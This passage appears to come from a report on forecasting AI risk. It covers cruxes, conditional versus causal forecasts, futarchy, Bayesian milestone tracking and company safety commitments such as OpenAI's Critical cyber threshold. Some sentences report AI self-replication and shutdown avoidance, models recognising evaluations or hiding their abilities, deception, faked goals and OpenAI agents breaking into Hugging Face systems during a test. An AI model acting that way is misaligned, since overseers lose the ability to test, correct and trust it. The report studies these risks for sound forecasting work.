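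That last result holds whenever two people give a milestone the same probability. Its VOD can't be positive, because both overall forecasts average the cases with and without the milestone using the same weights, which can hide some of the disagreement within each case. Good candidates for bringing two people's forecasts together are events whose probability they dispute but whose implications they largely agree on.

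### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The "concerned" group had 11 experts, and the "skeptic" group had nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks they read, talked online and searched for *cruxes*, which are milestones that would change their minds. Most of these milestones would be reached or missed by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

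Their forecasts barely converged. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

The near-term cruxes were also expected to narrow the disagreement only slightly. One of the best would be expected to close about 5% of the gap when it resolves in 2030, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated a typical pair. This is less surprising given how VOD is calculated. For a milestone to completely close a gap between 0.12% and 20%, both sides would need to agree about its implications, and one side would need to think it more than 160 times as likely as the other did. People rarely disagree that much about events a few years away.

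One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without one. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI capability were weak cruxes, though people discuss them far more often.

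Most of the dispute lay beyond 2030. Skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A milestone due by 2030 can't provide much evidence about which of these timetables is right.

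The result of *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, in *Risk Analysis*) resembles that of an earlier tournament, in which neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). This resistance to changing one's mind also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

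### Reliability and cost

Value of information (VOI) depends on what people say they would believe after an event, and nobody has yet checked whether their beliefs change that way. In the conditional trees study, forecasters often committed the conjunction fallacy at first. Their ratings could also be unstable. Every superforecaster gave the deep learning revenue question a value of zero in the one-minute round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the slower survey.

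The researchers also could not reliably guess which questions experts would find informative. To save the experts' time, they had colleagues who knew the experts' views pick the questions. As a check, they kept one question, about AI making purchases, chosen at random from the bottom half of the list. The experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030. Some of the 60 or so interview questions left out of the slower surveys may therefore have been better than those included.

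Small changes in the inputs can also change a score a lot. If the invented analyst gave a law a 40% chance after an incident instead of 60%, the incident would score about 4% of the maximum, and at 80% it would score about 25%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that single probabilities are often the wrong tool for AI risk because the main problem is ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one known side and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. An analyst who is this unsure about a testing law should calculate VOI for several plausible inputs and keep the milestones that score well with most of them.

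The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues needed two dozen interviews, a team of question writers and several surveys to produce their ranking. They recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could write or filter the questions. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to support researchers with opposing views in another field, but they did not test whether a model can find milestones with high VOI.

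Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a larger follow-up open to the public since August 2024, collects forecasts of extinction, four of the study's most informative milestones, and extinction conditional on each milestone. From 2030, researchers could ask the original participants for new forecasts and check whether these had changed as the participants predicted. Forecasters of AI law could run the same test sooner, because many questions about draft bills and committee votes resolve within a year or two.

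## Does a conditional forecast show what a policy would do?

A conditional forecast usually doesn't show what a policy would do, because the reasons a government adopts a policy often affect the outcome too. A ministry tracking a milestone wants to know what to believe once the event has happened. If the ministry can cause the event, by passing a law or signing a treaty, it also wants to know what difference its action would make. The two answers can be opposite, since governments may adopt a policy mostly when a risk is high, and the policy may still reduce that risk.

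### A treaty that looks dangerous

In another invented case, governments are considering a treaty to limit AI development. Half of the possible worlds are dangerous and half are safe. Danger makes governments more willing to act, so they sign the treaty in 60% of the dangerous worlds and only 10% of the safe ones. The treaty works, and halves the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% in dangerous worlds and from 2% to 1% in safe ones. Out of 1,000 worlds:

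| | Worlds | Risk in each | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, treaty | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Safe, treaty | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Dangerous, no treaty | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Safe, no treaty | 450 | 2% | 9 |

The conditional forecasts are

P(catastrophe if treaty) = 30.5 / 350 ≈ 8.7%

P(catastrophe if no treaty) = 49 / 650 ≈ 7.5%

Both figures are correct, but someone who read them as policy advice would reject a treaty that halves the risk. The forecast risk is higher with a treaty because 86% of the worlds with one are dangerous, compared with 31% of the worlds without one.

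The treaty's effect is the difference in risk when only the treaty changes and the mix of worlds stays the same. If governments signed in all 1,000 worlds, there would be 500 × 10% + 500 × 1% = 55 expected catastrophes, a risk of 5.5%. If they never signed, there would be 110, a risk of 11%. Statisticians write a conditional forecast as P(catastrophe | treaty) and the 5.5% risk as P(catastrophe | do(treaty)), where "do" means that someone imposes the treaty whatever the circumstances. The level of danger is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the policy and the outcome.

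Medical researchers know this problem well. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself has little effect.

Forecasts about AI policy can go wrong in the same way. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a blog post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked the language model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion of damage. The model gave 62% if the US passed a law by the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself only a 1.5% chance, reasoning that only a severe shock could get one through Congress so quickly. A politician who saw just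 the 62% and the 8% might conclude that a pause causes disasters.

### Letting forecasts choose the policy

This gap matters most when forecasts decide the policy directly. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 and later called their use in government *futarchy*. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of success, such as national welfare. Traders would then bet on that measure under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the best forecast. Traders who bet on the outcome under a rejected policy would get their money back.

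The refunds create a second problem even without a confounder. Nobody can check a forecast about a policy that the government didn't adopt, so a trader loses no money on a false forecast if it gets that policy rejected. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that traders can exploit this. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises their result, a fully informed trader who doesn't care which option wins may still profit by getting a worse one chosen.

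Suppose a ministry will adopt whichever of two bills has the better forecast chance of preventing a serious AI incident. It pays each expert for improving the Brier score of the previous forecast, but only for the bill it adopts:

| | Current forecast | Expert's belief | Honest report | Manipulative report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A prevents an incident | 40% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bill B prevents an incident | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
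| Bill adopted | | | B | A |
| Expert's expected payment | | | 0 | 0.1225 |

If the expert is honest, the ministry adopts Bill B, and she earns nothing because the forecast for that bill was already right. If she marks Bill B down to 70%, the ministry adopts Bill A, the worse bill, and she expects to earn (0.75 − 0.40)² = 0.1225 for correcting Bill A's forecast. Her false forecast for Bill B is never tested, because the ministry doesn't adopt that bill.

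*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, forecasters may have a reason to misreport under any scoring rule.

### Why honest forecasts need a random choice

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues found when forecasters in a decision market do best by reporting what they believe. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states their theorem that a decision market is strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if and only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen.

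1. After the last forecast, the ministry draws a bill at random. It might give the leading bill a 90% chance and the other 10%.
2. It pays only for forecasts about the bill it draws, but divides each payment by that bill's chance of being drawn. Payments for a bill with a 10% chance are therefore ten times as large.
3. The chance and the division cancel out. If S is the ordinary payment for a bill and φ is its chance of being drawn, the expected payment is φ × (S / φ) = S.
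4. Each expert therefore expects to earn what she would have earned if the ministry could test both bills and score every forecast. In that case an ordinary proper scoring rule already rewards honesty.

In the example, an honest expert now expects 0.1225 for Bill A and nothing for Bill B. If she lowers her forecast for Bill B to 70%, she still expects 0.1225 for Bill A but loses (0.80 − 0.70)² = 0.01 on Bill B, so lying reduces her expected total to 0.1125. She can no longer gain by changing which bill is likely to win. If either bill had no chance of being drawn, its forecasts would never count, and she could lie about it without penalty.

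The random draw also removes the confounder, because its result doesn't depend on hidden danger. But the ministry must sometimes adopt the bill it expects to do worse. It can make this rare, though *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make the payments highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses. If the ministry gave that bill a 1% chance of adoption, it would have to multiply payments by 100.

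There are ways around the theorem in special settings. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a system in which people report at the same time, without seeing one another's answers. Nobody can be sure which decision their own report will lead to, and under certain technical conditions this uncertainty can replace the lottery. Another approach is to ask an expert only how well the recommended option will do. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, an expert can be given an incentive to answer that question honestly, but not to say honestly how well the other options would have done.

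### The 2025 dispute over futarchy

Hanson knew about confounding from the start. His slides for *Conditional Markets* list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems, and he says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999. In 2015, a blogger called Anders_H made the case against futarchy more generally in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the post's example, whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both who wins a US election and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack, so the market misstates the danger of electing one candidate.

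In June 2025 Dynomight renewed the criticism with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails, and nobody knows which it is. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice. But if traders may learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, its contracts are a bargain at any price below $1. If the coin always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and buyers will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A and buyers of coin B will get their money back.

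Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, ran this experiment. The truth about coin B was due to be revealed a day before the market closed. Traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%, although everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads.

Dynomight also argued that no change to the payouts could fix the problem. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the government adopts a policy, but disagree about what the policy would do in cases where the government currently wouldn't adopt it. Their bets count only if the policy is adopted, so any payout formula gives them reason to bid the same amount, even though they disagree about what the policy would do if the government imposed it in every case.

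In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the coin prices were badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He replied that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and someone then uses it to decide. Governments could avoid this by announcing the time of a decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. Dynomight had also designed a version in which the market might close at any moment, before or after the truth came out. The bias then lasts until the close, so coin B should trade at about 74 cents just before an early close, which is higher than coin A's price. In response, Hanson proposed holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

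Others took positions in between. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in Manifold's newsletter, compared the flaw to gerrymandering, a real defect that designers of elections have to guard against. One commenter under Dynomight's post argued that prices are unreliable mainly for options that look unlikely to win, so a market might still identify the best policy while misjudging the others. Bailey's experiment counts against relying on this, because coin B was mispriced even though it was in the lead.

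Both sides accept that a conditional price can differ from a causal effect, and that making decisions at random would remove the difference. They disagree about how often governments could meet Hanson's conditions. These conditions look hard to meet for AI policy, because officials may have classified evidence about a dangerous system, and a government is unlikely to let them bet using that evidence. In the invented treaty case, such hidden evidence makes a good treaty look harmful.

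### Four ways to ask about effects

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt, since cancelling a good change at random usually does less harm than making a bad one. The forecast of what happens without a proposal must then be based on those random rejections. If a lottery blocked 5% of the treaties in the invented example, the overall risk without a treaty would rise only from 7.5% to 7.8%, still below the 8.7% with one. But in the cases where the lottery blocked a treaty, the risk would be 17.4%, twice the risk with a treaty. Hanson's version works if traders can already see that a proposal is about to pass, because then only the lottery could stop it. No government will scrap a treaty by lottery, but a regulator might randomly choose which AI companies to inspect first.

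*Condition on facts known just before the decision.* If forecasters could see whether the world was dangerous, they would compare 10% with 20%, or 1% with 2%, and get the treaty's effect right. An imperfect measure helps less. Suppose an official threat assessment is right 80% of the time in both kinds of world, while governments still decide according to the actual danger:

| Official assessment | Risk if treaty signed | Risk if not signed | Risk if treaty imposed | Risk if treaty ruled out |
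|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.6% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Safe | 6.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% |

When the assessment is "dangerous", the conditional forecasts now show that the treaty helps, but they understate how much. When the assessment is "safe", the treaty still looks harmful, because governments that sign despite a reassuring assessment have probably seen more worrying evidence.

Surveys can ask forecasters directly what effect a policy would have. In the survey of economists and AI experts described earlier, Karger and colleagues asked respondents to predict the marginal effect of six policies on GDP and labour force participation, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress and then assuming rapid progress. They also asked which policies respondents supported. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% a universal basic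 income, and 13.7% a job guarantee. Support depends on a person's values as well as on the effects they expect, which is a good reason to ask about the two separately.

In the same study, experts expected labor force participation to fall by 2050 under rapid AI progress, but they attributed only around half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Someone who read the conditional forecast as AI's effect would therefore have put that effect at about twice the experts' own estimate.

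*One approach is to ask about both options in the same world.* FutureSearch tells its forecasting model to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. For the treaty, the question could be: "Take the world as it is on the morning of the vote. What is the risk of catastrophe if the governments sign, and what is it if they don't?" A forecaster can be unsure how dangerous that world is, but has to use the same uncertainty for both answers. FutureSearch thinks this works when one person decides, gives the forecaster the context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Those conditions often hold in grantmaking, its main example. They don't hold for Congress, and FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed its own example about the AI pause. It offers no experiment comparing its answers with measured effects.

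The last two methods take few resources, but no one can score them fully because only one option ever happens. If a policy applies to many companies or regions and a lottery decides which get it first, researchers can compare the average predicted effect with the measured difference between those that have the policy and those still waiting.

### Warning and choosing

The ordinary conditional forecast is the right one to use for warning. An emergency planner who learns that other governments have signed the hypothetical treaty should raise her estimate of catastrophe from 8.0% to 8.7%, because the signing suggests that they have seen danger. Removing the confounder would remove this information from the forecast. Similarly, if Congress unexpectedly passed a pause on AI training, an insurer would be right to ask what danger had prompted the decision.

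A minister deciding whether to sign needs to know the effect of signing, which is a fall from 11% to 5.5% if he knows nothing about the level of danger. If he has seen evidence about that level, he should use the figures for the world he thinks he is in. He may need to ask both kinds of question at once, as Karger and colleagues did when they asked what a policy would do under rapid AI progress. He can then choose the policy while preparing for the speed of AI progress as a given condition.

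## How does if-then tracking work once events begin to arrive?

Paths and conditional forecasts set out in advance what analysts expect. Once events arrive, *if-then tracking* means deciding which milestones have occurred, revising the probabilities of the paths, and telling decision-makers when a revision matters. Finding measures that keep working for several years is harder than the arithmetic, which is easy. It is also harder to predict whether governments and companies will do what they promised when a trigger condition is met.

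### The tracking cycle

Suppose that a second invented country has no AI testing law, and that its ministry starts tracking in January 2027.

1. The ministry lists its paths and gives each a probability. At the end of 2029 a binding testing law is in force (accelerate, 30%), the rules are much as they were (hold, 45%), or the country has weakened existing duties (regress, 25%).
2. It picks milestones, preferably by value of information, and gives each one a date and a resolution rule. One reads: "By 31 December 2027 the government publishes a draft testing bill in the official gazette."
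3. It writes down how likely the milestone is on each path. The bill is 70% likely on the accelerate path, 30% on hold and 2% on regress.
4. When the milestone occurs or its date passes, the ministry updates the probabilities of the paths.
5. It reviews its decisions at triggers that it set in advance. If the accelerate path rises above 50%, the ministry starts hiring for a testing body. If the path falls below 15%, the ministry spends the money elsewhere.

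The update uses *Bayes' rule*: multiply each path's probability by the chance of what happened on that path, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. Hold and regress together have a probability of 70%, and the bill is 20% likely on average across them. The accelerate path therefore moves to one of two values:

P(accelerate if the bill appears) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 60%

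P(accelerate if the deadline passes) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 14%

| Path | At the start | Chance of the bill by the deadline | After the bill | After a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 30% | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| Hold | 45% | 30% | 39% | 48% |
| Regress | 25% | 2% | 1% | 38% |

Trackers tend to overlook deadlines that pass quietly, but here the deadline is more likely than not to be missed (65%), and a miss raises the probability of the regress path from 25% to 38%. The ministry can learn this much from a miss only because the bill was likely on the accelerate path. If the bill had been 7% likely on that path and 2% likely otherwise, its appearance would still have raised that path's probability from 30% to 60%, but a missed deadline would have lowered it only to 29%.

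The ministry should revise its probabilities during 2027 rather than wait until the end of the year. If the bill is equally likely to appear in any month of 2027, the probability of the accelerate path should fall to about 24% after six months without one. A late bill is still evidence for the accelerate path. Suppose the chance of the bill first appearing in the first half of 2028 was originally 15% on that path and 10% otherwise. If it appears in March, the path's probability rises from 14% to 39%, compared with 60% if the bill had been on time.

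Overlapping milestones are easy to count twice. Suppose the ministry also tracks whether the government requests money for a testing body in the next budget, which is 60% likely on the accelerate path and 20% likely otherwise. Applying those figures after the bill has appeared would raise the probability of the accelerate path from 60% to 82%. But a government that has published a bill usually requests the money too. If the request is then 80% likely on the accelerate path and 60% likely otherwise, the probability should rise only to 67%.

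### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend a looser version of this routine in their RAND review of AGI forecasts. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They used language models to write drafts for the review and found wrong and invented citations in them, as well as claims that went further than their sources. They say they checked every reference. The review mostly summarises other people's research, so its advice is more useful than its individual figures.

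Some want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Predicted dates for AGI are a poor basis for a plan because they change so much. The median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held a year apart, and changing the wording of the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. But Bayes' rule requires probabilities, so a ministry that wants to know how much a draft bill should change its plans has to assign at least rough probabilities to its scenarios.

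The review also proposes a trigger for AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. It doesn't specify how many projects the systems must complete, how reliably, or who decides whether they have. A version that two people could resolve in the same way might read: "By 31 December 2027 an independent evaluator reports that an AI system, without human help, completed at least half of 20 unpublished software projects that each take an experienced engineer 80 hours or more." The trigger about AI automating more than half of AI research needs a definition of "half". AI could write most of a company's code while people still chose every experiment, so the trigger could be met on one measure but not on another. The companies also own much of the data needed to settle the question.

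The summary calls for explicit triggers, but a later chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years, and that no single result changed policy much. The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires people to meet and reconsider but doesn't dictate what they decide. Such a trigger is easier to adopt but also easier to ignore, because a government can hold the meeting and change nothing.

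They also warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be no time to watch, update and then act. If a testing law takes 18 months to draft, pass and enforce, and the best milestone gives 12 months' notice, the law will come too late even with perfect tracking. The ministry would have to do the slow work in advance, such as getting legal powers and hiring engineers, and save the trigger for steps it can take in weeks. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government can wait for signs of job displacement before paying out more support, but that the legislative and administrative work behind that support takes years.

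### Promises tied to a trigger

An *if-then commitment* goes further than a review because someone promises in advance to take a particular action. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the general form. A developer promises to have specific protections ready by the time a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay deployment if they aren't. His earlier Carnegie paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), says the approach is appealing because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what to do if it comes. By the time that paper came out, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by an AI summit in France in 2025.

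Karnofsky described a practice that companies had already begun. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. But according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would not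 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, the old promise had depended on an unwritten condition about what rivals and governments would do.

Critics and supporters of the change can both find evidence in the policy's history. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the old version with strengthening safeguards at Anthropic and getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He also argues that Anthropic had altered requirements when they became inconvenient, and that the new version largely gives up hard commitments.

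Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. Four of them came after the February rewrite. Many of the changes may be small, but a forecast of what Anthropic will do in 2029 under a clause in today's policy depends first on whether the clause will still be there.

### What happened when OpenAI's threshold was met

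OpenAI's written promise stayed in place, and in 2026 one of its models met the condition. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" in that case until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't define that standard, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes.

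Four OpenAI posts from 2026 give most of the sequence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced the first suspicion about a model called Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the pauses, which affected reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour). *Path to Astra* announced the formal finding, and *Safety overview* announced the release.

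| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | It pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports on its safeguards | Its largest planned training run stays on hold; smaller runs continue |
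| 28 August | New security requirements are in place | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold | Some small experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | |

The question "Will OpenAI halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level?" would have been hard to resolve. OpenAI delayed some of its most important training, at what it called great cost, but it did not report stopping all work on Astra at any point in August. By the time it declared the threshold met, it had restarted the large run and judged its safeguards good enough for release. If the framework's requirement took effect only with that declaration, no halt was due. On a stricter reading, development should have stopped completely on 7 August, when the company first had serious evidence and was still building its protections.

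The framework lets OpenAI choose between these readings, because the company decides when a model has met the threshold, what the Critical standard requires and whether its safeguards meet that standard. Much of the published evidence also comes from OpenAI's own tests. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that safeguards might block even legitimate work.

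The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, and began before OpenAI had said that any model might be Critical. Most watchers had the Critical threshold on their lists, and anyone who tracked only that threshold would have missed one of the clearest slowdowns of the year.

Since then, a Critical rating has become fairly common at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (27 October 2026) reported that the company had released a cheaper model at the same level to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which also meet the threshold (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That makes at least four Critical models on the market within three months. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a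 model the company held back, and says that models now need a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment.

A tracker should therefore retire "OpenAI declares a model Critical in cybersecurity" and look for the next uncertain event. One candidate is a model reaching the Critical level for AI that improves AI, where the framework again commits OpenAI to a halt. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the level below Critical in this category. A model would qualify as Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time for a major improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024, perhaps to four weeks, and kept this up for several months. The speed test illustrates RAND's warning about late evidence. If OpenAI needed three months to confirm the speed-up, about three new generations of models could appear before the trigger was met.

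### Forecasting the trigger and the action separately

The chance that a model crosses a threshold is one forecast, and the chance that its developer then does what it promised is another. Suppose an invented company has promised to stop training any model that can run a major cyberattack alone. An analyst might break the promise down like this:

| Question | Probability, if all the earlier answers are yes |
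|---|---|
| Will the company build such a model by the end of 2028? | 60% |
| Will the promise still be in its policy? | 70% |
| Will it declare that the model has crossed the threshold? | 80% |
| Will it stop training completely? | 50% |

The chance of a full halt by this route is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 17%. A minister who knows only the 60%, and assumes that the company will keep its word, will put the chance at 60%, more than three times the analyst's estimate. The minister may then omit the law or inspection needed if the company carried on. In 2026, Anthropic's case depended on the second question and OpenAI's on the fourth.

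The total chance is somewhat higher, as with the eight-step route to a testing law, because a company may also stop for other reasons, such as an accident or a court order. A good tracker defines the action as carefully as the trigger. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks but did not pause all training of Astra, so whether "OpenAI pauses training" was true depends on which kind of pause the tracker meant.

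*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that triggers have already been met many times without the action following. It lists triggers that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as an AI system appearing to deceive people or pretending to share their goals. The post claims that AI models have since done all of these things or come close, so companies should now pause as though they had made the promise then. RAND's review draws a milder conclusion from similar history, that people find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance and then disagree about what it means when AI crosses it.

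The post is limited as evidence because its author wrote the list after seeing what AI systems had done. Someone in 2020 might have picked other triggers, some of which would not have fired. The argument would be much stronger if it used commitments that people wrote down in advance, and those made since 2023 now provide a few cases. These suggest that companies change their behaviour when a danger becomes concrete, but by less than an outsider would expect from the plain wording of their promises.

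### When the measure breaks down

A milestone can fail because people don't act on it, or because they can no longer tell whether it has occurred. Many AI milestones depend on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and these quickly become outdated.

Some tests become too easy to be useful milestones. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on it and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Whether a model reached a milestone set at 88% would now depend on small differences that may have little to do with ability. In the same review, Sarma and colleagues recommend FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a test designed to last much longer. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September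 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has already declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated.

Other benchmarks turn out to contain errors or leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, was for a time a standard test of coding ability, but OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. If a forecaster had asked when a model would score 95%, a model might have reached that score by memorising the answers, without the forecaster knowing.

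A measure can also become unreliable once models exceed its range. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published three incompatible horizons for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust. If a milestone had required a horizon between the lowest and highest, one analyst could have cited METR to declare it met and another to declare it missed. The month before, METR had warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. RAND's trigger of a software project lasting several weeks means at least 80 hours of work, so METR's tasks at the time could not have reliably shown whether the trigger had been met.

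Models can also react to being tested. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a safety milestone may resolve "yes" even though the model is no safer. For models that hide what they can do, OpenAI's framework suggests assuming the highest ability they might plausibly have.

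### Replacing a dead indicator

A tracker has to replace a broken measure without using the change to improve an old forecast. A few rules make this easier to check:

1. Say in advance what counts as failure. The measure is dead if its publisher withdraws it or calls it unreliable, or if the three best models all score above 95%.
2. If the milestone had clearly occurred, or its date had passed, before the measure failed, let the result stand. Otherwise mark the question "void", which means neither yes nor no.
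3. Keep the old question, its probabilities and the reason for closing it where readers can find them.
4. Choose the new measure before seeing what it would show, or ask someone who hasn't seen the results to choose it.
5. Start from the current probability of each path, and write down how likely the new milestone is on each one.

The "void" label matters because a broken measure can be mistaken for a missed deadline. Suppose a benchmark score replaced the draft bill in the ministry's example, with the same chances of 70% and 20%. If the publisher withdrew the benchmark in March and the ministry recorded a miss in December, the probability of the accelerate path would fall from 30% to 14% only because the benchmark was withdrawn. Marking the question void keeps the probability at 30%.

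Suppose the ministry then finds a rougher measure, which is 50% likely to reach its threshold on the accelerate path and 25% likely otherwise. A "yes" would raise the probability of that path to 46%, and a "no" would lower it to 22%. These changes are smaller than the old benchmark would have produced because the new measure is less informative. A tracker who kept the old 70% and 20% would overstate how much the new measure's result reveals about the path.

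OpenAI had to replace a measure of this kind while it was assessing Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Using recent flaws was a sensible way to reduce that risk. But OpenAI wrote the new test, ran it and graded its own model, so an outside tracker would want an independent group to repeat it. If the ministry has the resources, it should also run the old and new measures side by side for a few months before using either to decide whether a milestone has been reached.

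## How do you grade scenarios that carried no probabilities?

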